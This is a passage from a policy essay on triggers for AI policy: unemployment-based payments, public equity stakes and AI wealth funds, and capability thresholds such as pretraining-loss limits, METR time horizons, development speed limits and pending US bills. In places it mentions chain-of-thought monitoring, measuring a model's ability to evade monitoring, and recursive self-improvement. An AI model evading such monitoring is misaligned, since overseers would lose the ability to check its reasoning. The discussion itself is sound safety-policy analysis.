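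Korinek (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in a working paper for the Brookings Institution. If wages fell far enough, people would need income from owning capital or from public benefits. Korinek accepts that the government might encourage work for a time, because work also gives people purpose and social connections, but conjectures that society would do better in the long run to provide these in other ways.

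Anthropic accepts that the disruption could be temporary or lasting, and warns that the right measure for one can be wrong for the other. Tax credits for keeping staff could help a firm through a temporary shock. If the change were lasting, they would tie people's incomes to jobs that no longer had a purpose, so Anthropic would expect to phase out some of its earlier measures.

If unemployment rose from 5% to 12% and stayed there, the existing triggers would respond very differently. Extended Benefits would switch off within about two years, because 12% would no longer be higher than the rates of recent years. Under Sahm's formula, the full payment would continue every year, since the current rate would equal the peak: (12 − 5 − 2) / (12 − 5 − 2) = 1. That payment would be about $700 per adult a year, which could support spending in a recession but not replace anyone's wages.

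Economic growth could help to distinguish an ordinary recession from a lasting change. Output normally falls in a recession, whereas Anthropic's top tier combines record output with very high unemployment. A law could therefore start temporary payments on unemployment alone, and consider permanent ones only if output had kept rising while people stayed out of work. Sahm rejected output as a first trigger because the figures arrive late, are later revised, and are so volatile that a government would need two or three quarters to be sure. Those delays matter less for a decision about permanent support if temporary payments have already begun. The test could still fail if AI put so many people out of work that their lost spending pulled output down, which would make a lasting change look like a recession.

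## Public stakes and AI dividends, and when they would pay out

Several politicians and AI companies have proposed giving the public a share of the AI industry, which could provide an income that grows as wages shrink. Such a stake needs no trigger. If the government owns 5% of a company whose value rises from $1 trillion to $3 trillion, its stake grows from $50 billion to $150 billion without anyone measuring unemployment. Under the Windfall Clause, by contrast, a company would owe nothing until its profits passed a threshold.

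Three dates matter for a public stake: when the government acquires the shares, when they gain value, and when people receive cash they can spend. The American government acquired 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and by the following July the shares had risen by nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). But the United States has no sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) to pass the gain on to households. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that an executive order can't create one.

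The date the government acquires its shares matters more if it pays for them. If it buys them, waiting means paying more as the price rises, and a government with a deficit would have to borrow the money. If it takes half of a company for free, it gets the same half in 2032 as in 2027 and misses only the dividends in between. The reason to take free shares early is that the government may have less bargaining power later, when companies may be harder to tax.

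### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The bill would make companies pay a tax in newly issued shares, giving a public fund 50% of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving every existing owner's stake.

The tax applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from these activities:

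- running AI data centres
- making chips and other equipment for AI computing
- developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods changed
- researching or making advanced robots

The $200 million test is itself an economic trigger, though its threshold is very low. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was 235 times that threshold. Because the test uses revenue, a company can't escape it by reinvesting its profits.

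Sanders calls the tax one-time, but a company would also owe the fund a matching number of shares whenever it issued more to investors or staff. This would keep the fund's stake from shrinking, but it would also make raising money expensive. A company that sold a million new shares would have to give the fund another million for free.

Companies with other businesses would have only 90 days to split off their AI operations, whereas AT&T had about two years to break itself up in the 1980s. The fund would take half of the AI part. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

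### OpenAI's fund and Anthropic's accounts

According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI's April proposals included a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill.

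In July it emerged that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares, in the hope that other developers would do the same. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would join.

Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026) puts the value of 5% of OpenAI at about $42.6 billion. If the government sold it all at that price, it could make a one-time payment of $125 to each of 340 million Americans. If it kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value a year, each person would get about $5 a year. The government's stake would shrink from 5% to 4% if OpenAI later increased its number of shares by a quarter by issuing new ones to other investors.

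Anthropic favours individual accounts. The federal government already provides newborns with investment accounts, known as Trump accounts. Anthropic would make these permanent and extend them first to young adults entering work and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies, and people could withdraw money to retrain, relocate or earn a credential.

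Anthropic acknowledges that these accounts would not cushion job losses in the near future, and the arithmetic bears this out. A deposit of $1,000 that grew 7% a year would be worth about $1,400 after five years:

$1,000 × 1.07⁵ ≈ $1,403

That is less than one month of the $1,500 payments in the earlier example. Even with 30% annual growth, which would require extraordinary gains in AI shares, the account would hold about $3,700. To give someone a full year of payments after five years of 7% growth, the government would have to deposit about $12,800 now. Doing so for a labour force of 170 million would cost roughly $2.2 trillion.

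Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of an AI wealth fund. But Anthropic's framework mentions such funds only as something to study in case unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. If the government had to buy shares at that point, it would probably miss much of the price increase that was supposed to pay for the dividends.

### President Trump's talks

President Trump said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public" (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). Axios reported that he had voluntary stakes in mind (*Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payouts. The Congressional Research Service reported in August that the White House had released no details as of July (*AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private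 AI Firms*, 2026).

The government may not be legally able to invest in AI developers the way it invested in other companies. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts about 30 announced deals and says the government paid for its Intel shares with unspent grant money from the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Axios expects a deal with the AI developers to require an act of Congress.

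These are the dates under each plan:

| Plan | Public acquires shares | Shares gain value | Cash reaches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 90 days after the bill becomes law, or after a new company qualifies | Whenever AI companies become more valuable | When Congress passes a further law to spend the money |
| OpenAI's fund | When companies donate shares; no date set | When AI companies or the businesses using AI grow | No date set |
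| Anthropic's accounts | As the government opens and funds each account | Over years or decades | When holders withdraw money |
| Trump's talks | Not decided | Whenever the chosen companies become more valuable | Not decided |

### What a large fund could pay

Sen. Bernie Sanders's fund would be worth about $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 4% annual payout would distribute $280 billion, or about $820 for each of 340 million people. Sanders proposes 5%, which comes to just over $1,000 each but leaves less in the fund to grow.

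Neither sum could replace a wage. The lower one is about $69 a month. To pay everyone $1,500 a month at a 4% payout, the fund would need about $153 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

If the same $280 billion went only to people without work, it would pay about 15.6 million of them $1,500 a month, nearly enough to cover the roughly 17 million Americans who would be out of work at 10% unemployment. So a public fund could provide substantial income support if a trigger controlled who received the money. It might pay everyone a small dividend in ordinary years and switch to larger payments for the unemployed once unemployment crossed a threshold. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that dividend formulas may need to adapt in some way because AI's effects are uncertain. Switching would be politically awkward, though, because most voters would lose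 their cheque during a slump.

### Why cash arrives later than wealth

Companies that expect to grow usually reinvest their money instead of paying dividends. Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both struggled to make a profit because they spend so much on computers and energy. The dominant developer in the earlier profit example might be worth many trillions and still pay its shareholders nothing. A fund that owned half of it would be very rich but have no cash, so it would have to sell shares to pay people early.

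Sanders's bill makes that difficult because it bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion. To cover that from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other owners would receive as much as the fund. The fund's representatives on company boards could press for this, which would leave less money for research and new chips. Sanders might not object, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

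If Congress allowed sales, the fund could sell 4% of its remaining shares each year. After ten years, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 33%, assuming the company issued no new shares. The stake would still be worth more than at the start if share prices rose more than about 4% a year. But a company's shares can be hard to sell before it lists on a stock exchange. Under the bill, the Treasury could value such shares by appraisal, so the payout might depend on a price that no buyer had offered.

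Procedure would also delay payments. The bill only authorises Congress to spend up to the amount of the 5% dividend, less running costs, although Sanders's summary describes the dividend as something the fund would simply pay. A later law would have to divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care and housing. The amount also depends on the fund's average value over the fiscal year, so nobody would know the exact figure until the year ended on 30 September. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, companies without other businesses would hand over their shares around 1 April. Even if Congress passed the second law at once, people could hardly receive a full payment before the last months of 2027.

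Alaska took much longer. Its voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue. The state made the first deposit in 1977 and paid the first dividend, of $1,000, in 1982. Part of the delay came from a legal dispute over Alaska's plan to pay long-standing residents more, which the US Supreme Court struck down. An AI fund that received trillions of dollars in shares on its first day would not need years to build up savings, but it could easily face a lawsuit.

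The size of Alaska's dividend could still change after payments began. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The 1982 dividend was also $1,000, but prices had roughly tripled by 2025. The state's legislature now decides the amount each year while also funding schools and other services. Congress would have the same choice under Sanders's bill.

### Whether the government may take the shares

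The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill as unconstitutional. The most likely ground is the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. The bill offers none. It calls the transfer an excise tax (a tax on an activity), and the government doesn't normally compensate people for taxing them. A court would have to decide whether the transfer counts as a tax if companies can pay it only by handing over half their shares, including half the votes. The case could take years. If the fund eventually won, it would still receive half of each company, but that half could be worth less if the owners had moved valuable assets elsewhere in the meantime.

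Fairness is a separate question. DeHaven points out that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained their models on books, code, art and conversations from many generations. This is a reasonable argument for sharing some of the gains, but it doesn't justify a 50% share, or limiting it to Americans when much of the material came from abroad. It is also a weaker argument for taxing chip makers than for taxing the developers who used the material.

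OpenAI's plan avoids the constitutional problem because the company would give the shares voluntarily, but that also means the donors would decide how much the public received. A 5% stake from OpenAI alone would be worth less than 1% of Sanders's fund.

### Owner and regulator at once

A government with shares in AI companies would profit from the companies it is supposed to control. DeHaven says the government can't be neutral, because it also buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and sometimes prosecutes them. The conflict was already visible in July. OpenAI was discussing giving the government shares while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios the offer looked like a "political move". Zuckerman suspects a public fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation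 and competition.

The conflict could weaken capability thresholds, because every voter would have a small financial reason to oppose a safeguard that lowered AI share prices. If a safety test led a regulator to block a powerful model and AI shares fell by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and the annual dividend would fall by about $82 a person.

Sanders proposes giving the shares to an independent seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission's representatives on company boards could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. If that worked, the public might gain influence over decisions that an outside regulator would hear about too late.

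However, the president would still nominate the commissioners from lists that Senate and House leaders supplied. A later government might also want to use the votes differently. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that by October progressives were already considering how to use the government's stakes in private companies for their own goals, as they looked ahead to the 2028 election. Non-voting shares would limit this kind of interference but would not remove the temptation to protect the dividend, because its size would still depend on share prices.

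### If AI shares fall

The public would own half of each AI company and so would bear half of any fall in its value. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if share prices halved, a dividend of $820 would still fall to $410. The bill averages the fund's value over a year, which protects people against a bad month but not a long slump.

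Such a fall is quite possible even if AI turns out to be as important as its developers expect. The Congressional Research Service lists the American canals of the 1830s, the British railways of the 1840s and the internet companies of the late 1990s as examples of investors putting too much money into technologies that did change the economy. It also notes that eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500 index of American shares. Many people's retirement savings therefore already depend heavily on AI's success. A public fund would add to that risk and expose people without savings for the first time, though they would also have the most to gain from it.

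If unemployment rose, the dividend could rise or fall depending on the cause. If AI replaced many workers at a profit, share prices would probably rise along with unemployment, and the fund could pay more just as people needed it. If the AI boom collapsed, share prices would fall as unemployment rose, as in Furman's model. A public stake would therefore be useful insurance against profitable AI replacing workers, but it would protect them poorly in a crash, so ordinary unemployment benefits would still be necessary.

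### Gains that go elsewhere

Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News argue that Sanders's bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad. The bill partly addresses this by still taxing a company that moves its headquarters overseas through a merger if the old shareholders keep more than half of the new company, or if the company is still run mainly from the United States and does significant business there. It makes an exception for companies with substantial operations in their new country. These rules would not cover a new competitor that started abroad, and having to give up half of a company is a strong reason to start it somewhere else.

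The gains could also go to the businesses that use AI. A bank that replaced half its staff with cheap AI might become much more profitable without selling any AI, and Sanders's fund would own none of the bank. OpenAI's design would capture some of these gains because its fund could also buy shares in companies that use AI.

But spreading the investments more widely means gaining less if AI companies do best. Suppose AI companies make up 10% of the stock market. If they triple in value while the rest of the market stays flat, a fund that holds the whole market gains 20% and a fund that holds only AI companies gains 200%. If AI companies stay flat and their customers' success raises the rest of the market by 20%, the broad fund gains 18% and the AI fund gains nothing. A government that doesn't know who will profit from AI has a good reason to hold both, though even a broad fund would miss gains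 at companies that aren't publicly traded and savings that reach people as lower prices.

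## Triggers based on measured AI capabilities

Capability thresholds can trigger action before profits, wages or share prices change. They usually take the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place." For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must have filters that stop customers from getting that help.

The idea began with *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), which proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work until adequate safeguards were ready. Companies could take part voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or under a law. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, developed the if-then form in 2024. His paper *A Sketch of Potential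 Tripwire Capabilities for AI* listed abilities that could serve as the "if". He has since joined Anthropic.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all include thresholds for biological weapons and for AI research. All three are voluntary, and the companies do much of the testing themselves.

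Anthropic's biology threshold has already led the company to add safeguards. The policy in force in May 2025 set the threshold at a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. In one test, volunteers wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic didn't conclude that the model had crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with stricter filters and better protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The safeguards were ready on the day of release because Anthropic had built them in advance.

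OpenAI's highest threshold for AI research, in the version of its framework from April 2025, is full automation of that research. It gives two ways to recognise this:

- a leading indicator: an AI agent that does research better than human scientists
- a lagging indicator: an improvement as large as the one from its model o1 to its model o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks), with that pace lasting several months

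OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, with a leading and a lagging indicator. If a model meets either one, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be sufficient. The lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, sustained for several months. It would trigger late, because three months at that pace would produce about three new generations of models before OpenAI had confirmed the trend. The leading indicator, a superhuman AI research scientist, could trigger sooner, but it needs a good test of research ability. OpenAI has tested whether its models can reproduce code changes by its own engineers, which is only part of research.

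Google DeepMind uses a two-stage trigger. It sets an alert threshold on its tests below the dangerous level, so that a model should set off the alert before a later version becomes dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for biological and chemical weapons in August 2025.

These commitments have exceptions. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic once promised to stop training if its safeguards weren't adequate, but it dropped the unconditional version of that promise in February 2026. Both companies cite the risk of losing ground to less careful rivals. Even if they are right, a company may not take the planned action when the trigger fires.

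### Compute, dangerous tasks and general indices

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can fire earliest because developers know it roughly before training starts. But better methods produce the same ability from fewer operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.)

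Scores on dangerous tasks are the measure most closely tied to the harms that safeguards are meant to prevent, but they miss any danger that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the next large improvement in pretraining to bring transformative abilities, and says that developers may not be testing for them today.

General indices such as Epoch AI's measure a wider range of capabilities. METR's time horizon, another general measure, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks of that length. METR's David Rein explains this figure in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

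A general index can hide a dangerous skill that improves much faster than the rest. Its result also depends on which tasks it includes. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found none in one of them, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. A computer can check most of METR's tasks in software and mathematics. When METR added tasks that need more judgement, it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trigger for automated AI research might therefore fire too early if it used only tasks that are easy to score.

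### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids the choice of tasks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its developer then measures its predictions on text it hasn't seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower result means better predictions.

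Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, gives these measurements for OpenAI's models. He argues that most of what models can do comes from this first stage, and that later techniques mainly make use of it. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where this probability would be about 50%.

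He proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such a limit sets one condition for stopping and another for starting again.

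Models could reach the limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate but would have taken almost three years at the old one, so a company that planned its safeguards around the old trend would have been badly late.

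The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR estimates it at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and newer models train more heavily on code.

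More awkwardly for the proposal, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration in early 2026. As a possible reason, three METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, for instance to work through a problem in steps. If so, progress in that skill could raise test scores for years while loss barely changed.

### Anthropic's reply

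Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, along with his reasons for thinking that loss alone would make a poor limit. His main objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

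| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.90, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

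Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number by setting up training or formatting the test differently. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan would instead combine measures of a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

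Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" too, and had named advances outside pretraining as one of four difficulties. Kaplan's examples come mostly from a period when OpenAI was improving its models mainly after pretraining. As Mowshowitz points out, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has again contributed much more. A loss limit might have been almost useless in 2024 and fairly useful in 2026, but nobody knows whether it would stay useful in 2027.

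Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit would leave out. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch's index from its loss and its release date. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so

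6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. It may not hold, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov also found that the choice of text made little difference to his result, so OpenAI's use of code is somewhat less of a concern.

### Comparing loss between companies

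OpenAI and Anthropic divide text into tokens differently, which affects the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their averages are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second would be in the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities.

Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a careless version of the rule would make its models look much closer to the limit. He thinks a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting. OpenAI employees replied that the post wasn't a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. They seem right about the adjustment, since dividing the total by the number of characters would remove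 this difference, and Ivanov made a similar correction. The companies would still have to measure the same text. Each now uses its own code, so Kaplan says people can compare only the slopes.

### Whether the limit is worth having anyway

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged a simple version of the limit good but weaker than other ways to slow AI down. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that urgently wants a slowdown. They suspect that today's pretrained models are already good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then design better models despite the limit.

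Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but aren't yet using. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. When it ended, or when a company broke it, AI capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. A thief could also take the unused methods to a developer that had never accepted the limit. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They add that even with an overhang, a delay gives people time to prepare, and that developers might lift the limit gradually.

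Zach Stein-Perlman is more critical in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He thinks limiting what models can do is a bad way to slow progress, and would prefer caps on computing power or a delay before companies use new models. He also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe. This is a serious problem for Pachocki's milestone, because a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring could exist without being reliable.

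Larsen and colleagues would accept the loss limit if a reasonable third party administered it, though Pachocki does not name one. On the evidence so far, it would make sense as one of several limits. A company would have to stop if it reached either the loss limit or a limit on general ability, so the limits would cover both GPT-4.5's kind of progress and o3's.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's proposed speed limit would apply whenever a company trains a model that advances the frontier, rather than at a fixed level of ability. The company would have to wait before using that model for research on more capable models. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including the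 speed limit, which is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days in law. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment, as Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports. If every new generation depends on help from the one before, the length of the wait limits how many generations can follow one another in a year:

365 / length of the wait in days

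A 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. The 14-day wait would do little unless AI research became extraordinarily fast. The longer waits could constrain research much sooner, although researchers could still use older models during the wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes that Claude would need six more generations to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to a decisive level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Häggström wants development to stop altogether, so even the longer waits would probably not satisfy him.

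The speed limit still depends on a measurement, since someone must decide whether a model advances the frontier. That is easier than deciding whether the model can automate AI research, because evaluators can compare it with existing models. But a company could train a series of models that each fell just short of the frontier on its preferred index.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should set its own pace at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. A limit on all developers could help preserve Anthropic's lead. The voluntary wait mostly disadvantages Anthropic itself, but only slightly, because it lasts 14 days.

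### When the laws and bills would act

The laws and bills differ in how early they allow intervention. Congress had passed none of the three main American bills by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Law or proposal | When it acts | Strongest action |
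|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | During training, once the developer knows the model will reach 10²⁵ operations | Restricting or withdrawing the model |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly at release, for models above 10²⁶ operations | Fines for failing to disclose or report |
| Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* | When tests find a catastrophic risk | Blocking or reversing a release |
| FRONTIER Act | When the government finds a model dangerous | Blocking the model |
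| MONITOR Act | Before release | Refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | During development, through government evaluators inside companies | Limiting how fast capabilities grow |

The European law acts earliest, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks. The Commission can also apply these risk requirements to a model below the threshold because of the model's capabilities. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state stop a release. Its threshold may also be too high. If Kaplan's figures count all the training that the law counts, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

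In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could block a model, but developers would know less in advance about what would lead to a block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has a clearer decision point because it would require approval before an advanced model could be sold. A check at release or approval would come too late if the danger lies in a company's own use of the model.

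The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's speed limit. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if it became law in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If they are right, the limit would start after the acceleration it was meant to prevent.

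Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes using it to weaken companies' liability for harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's own standards far too low. All three bills would also leave stronger state laws in place.

### A model beyond the range of the test

A threshold is useless if the test can't register it. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

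chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

Suppose the longest tasks in the test take people 30 hours and a model completes 90% of them. Its horizon is 270 hours if b is 1, but about 130 hours if b is 1.5. The test has no tasks long enough to show which value is right, so whether a trigger set at 200 hours fires would depend on the value assumed for b. METR has added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

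Anthropic met this problem in February 2026. Its threshold was the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show it was below that level. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. They may well have been right, but their employer wanted to release the model.

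A rule could treat the threshold as crossed whenever tests can't rule that out, as Anthropic did for biology in 2025. This would cause more false alarms but also give companies a reason to pay for harder tests.

### A scale with no fixed unit

Epoch sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. A legislature could set a threshold at 170, but nobody could say in advance what a model with that score would be able to do.

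Hours seem more meaningful, though they aren't exact either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. If horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier data suggested, a threshold in hours could trigger almost five months early or late.

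A trigger could instead be based on the speed of progress, which this analysis suggests is easier to measure. The difficulty is choosing a period to compare against. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a higher AI-research threshold, which would be met if one year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was growth of about 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

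METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities were also advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But METR used a capability index to compare the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The two estimates of "twice as fast" have different starting points and units, so we can't tell from METR's figure whether progress had reached the old threshold.

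The cause is also disputed. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have had the same one-time improvement as OpenAI, whose progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed about a year later. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

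### A threshold that changes as models approach it

Companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. Eight days before Anthropic announced the extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet, so the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, the same month as the staff survey, Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped the comparison with an entry-level researcher.

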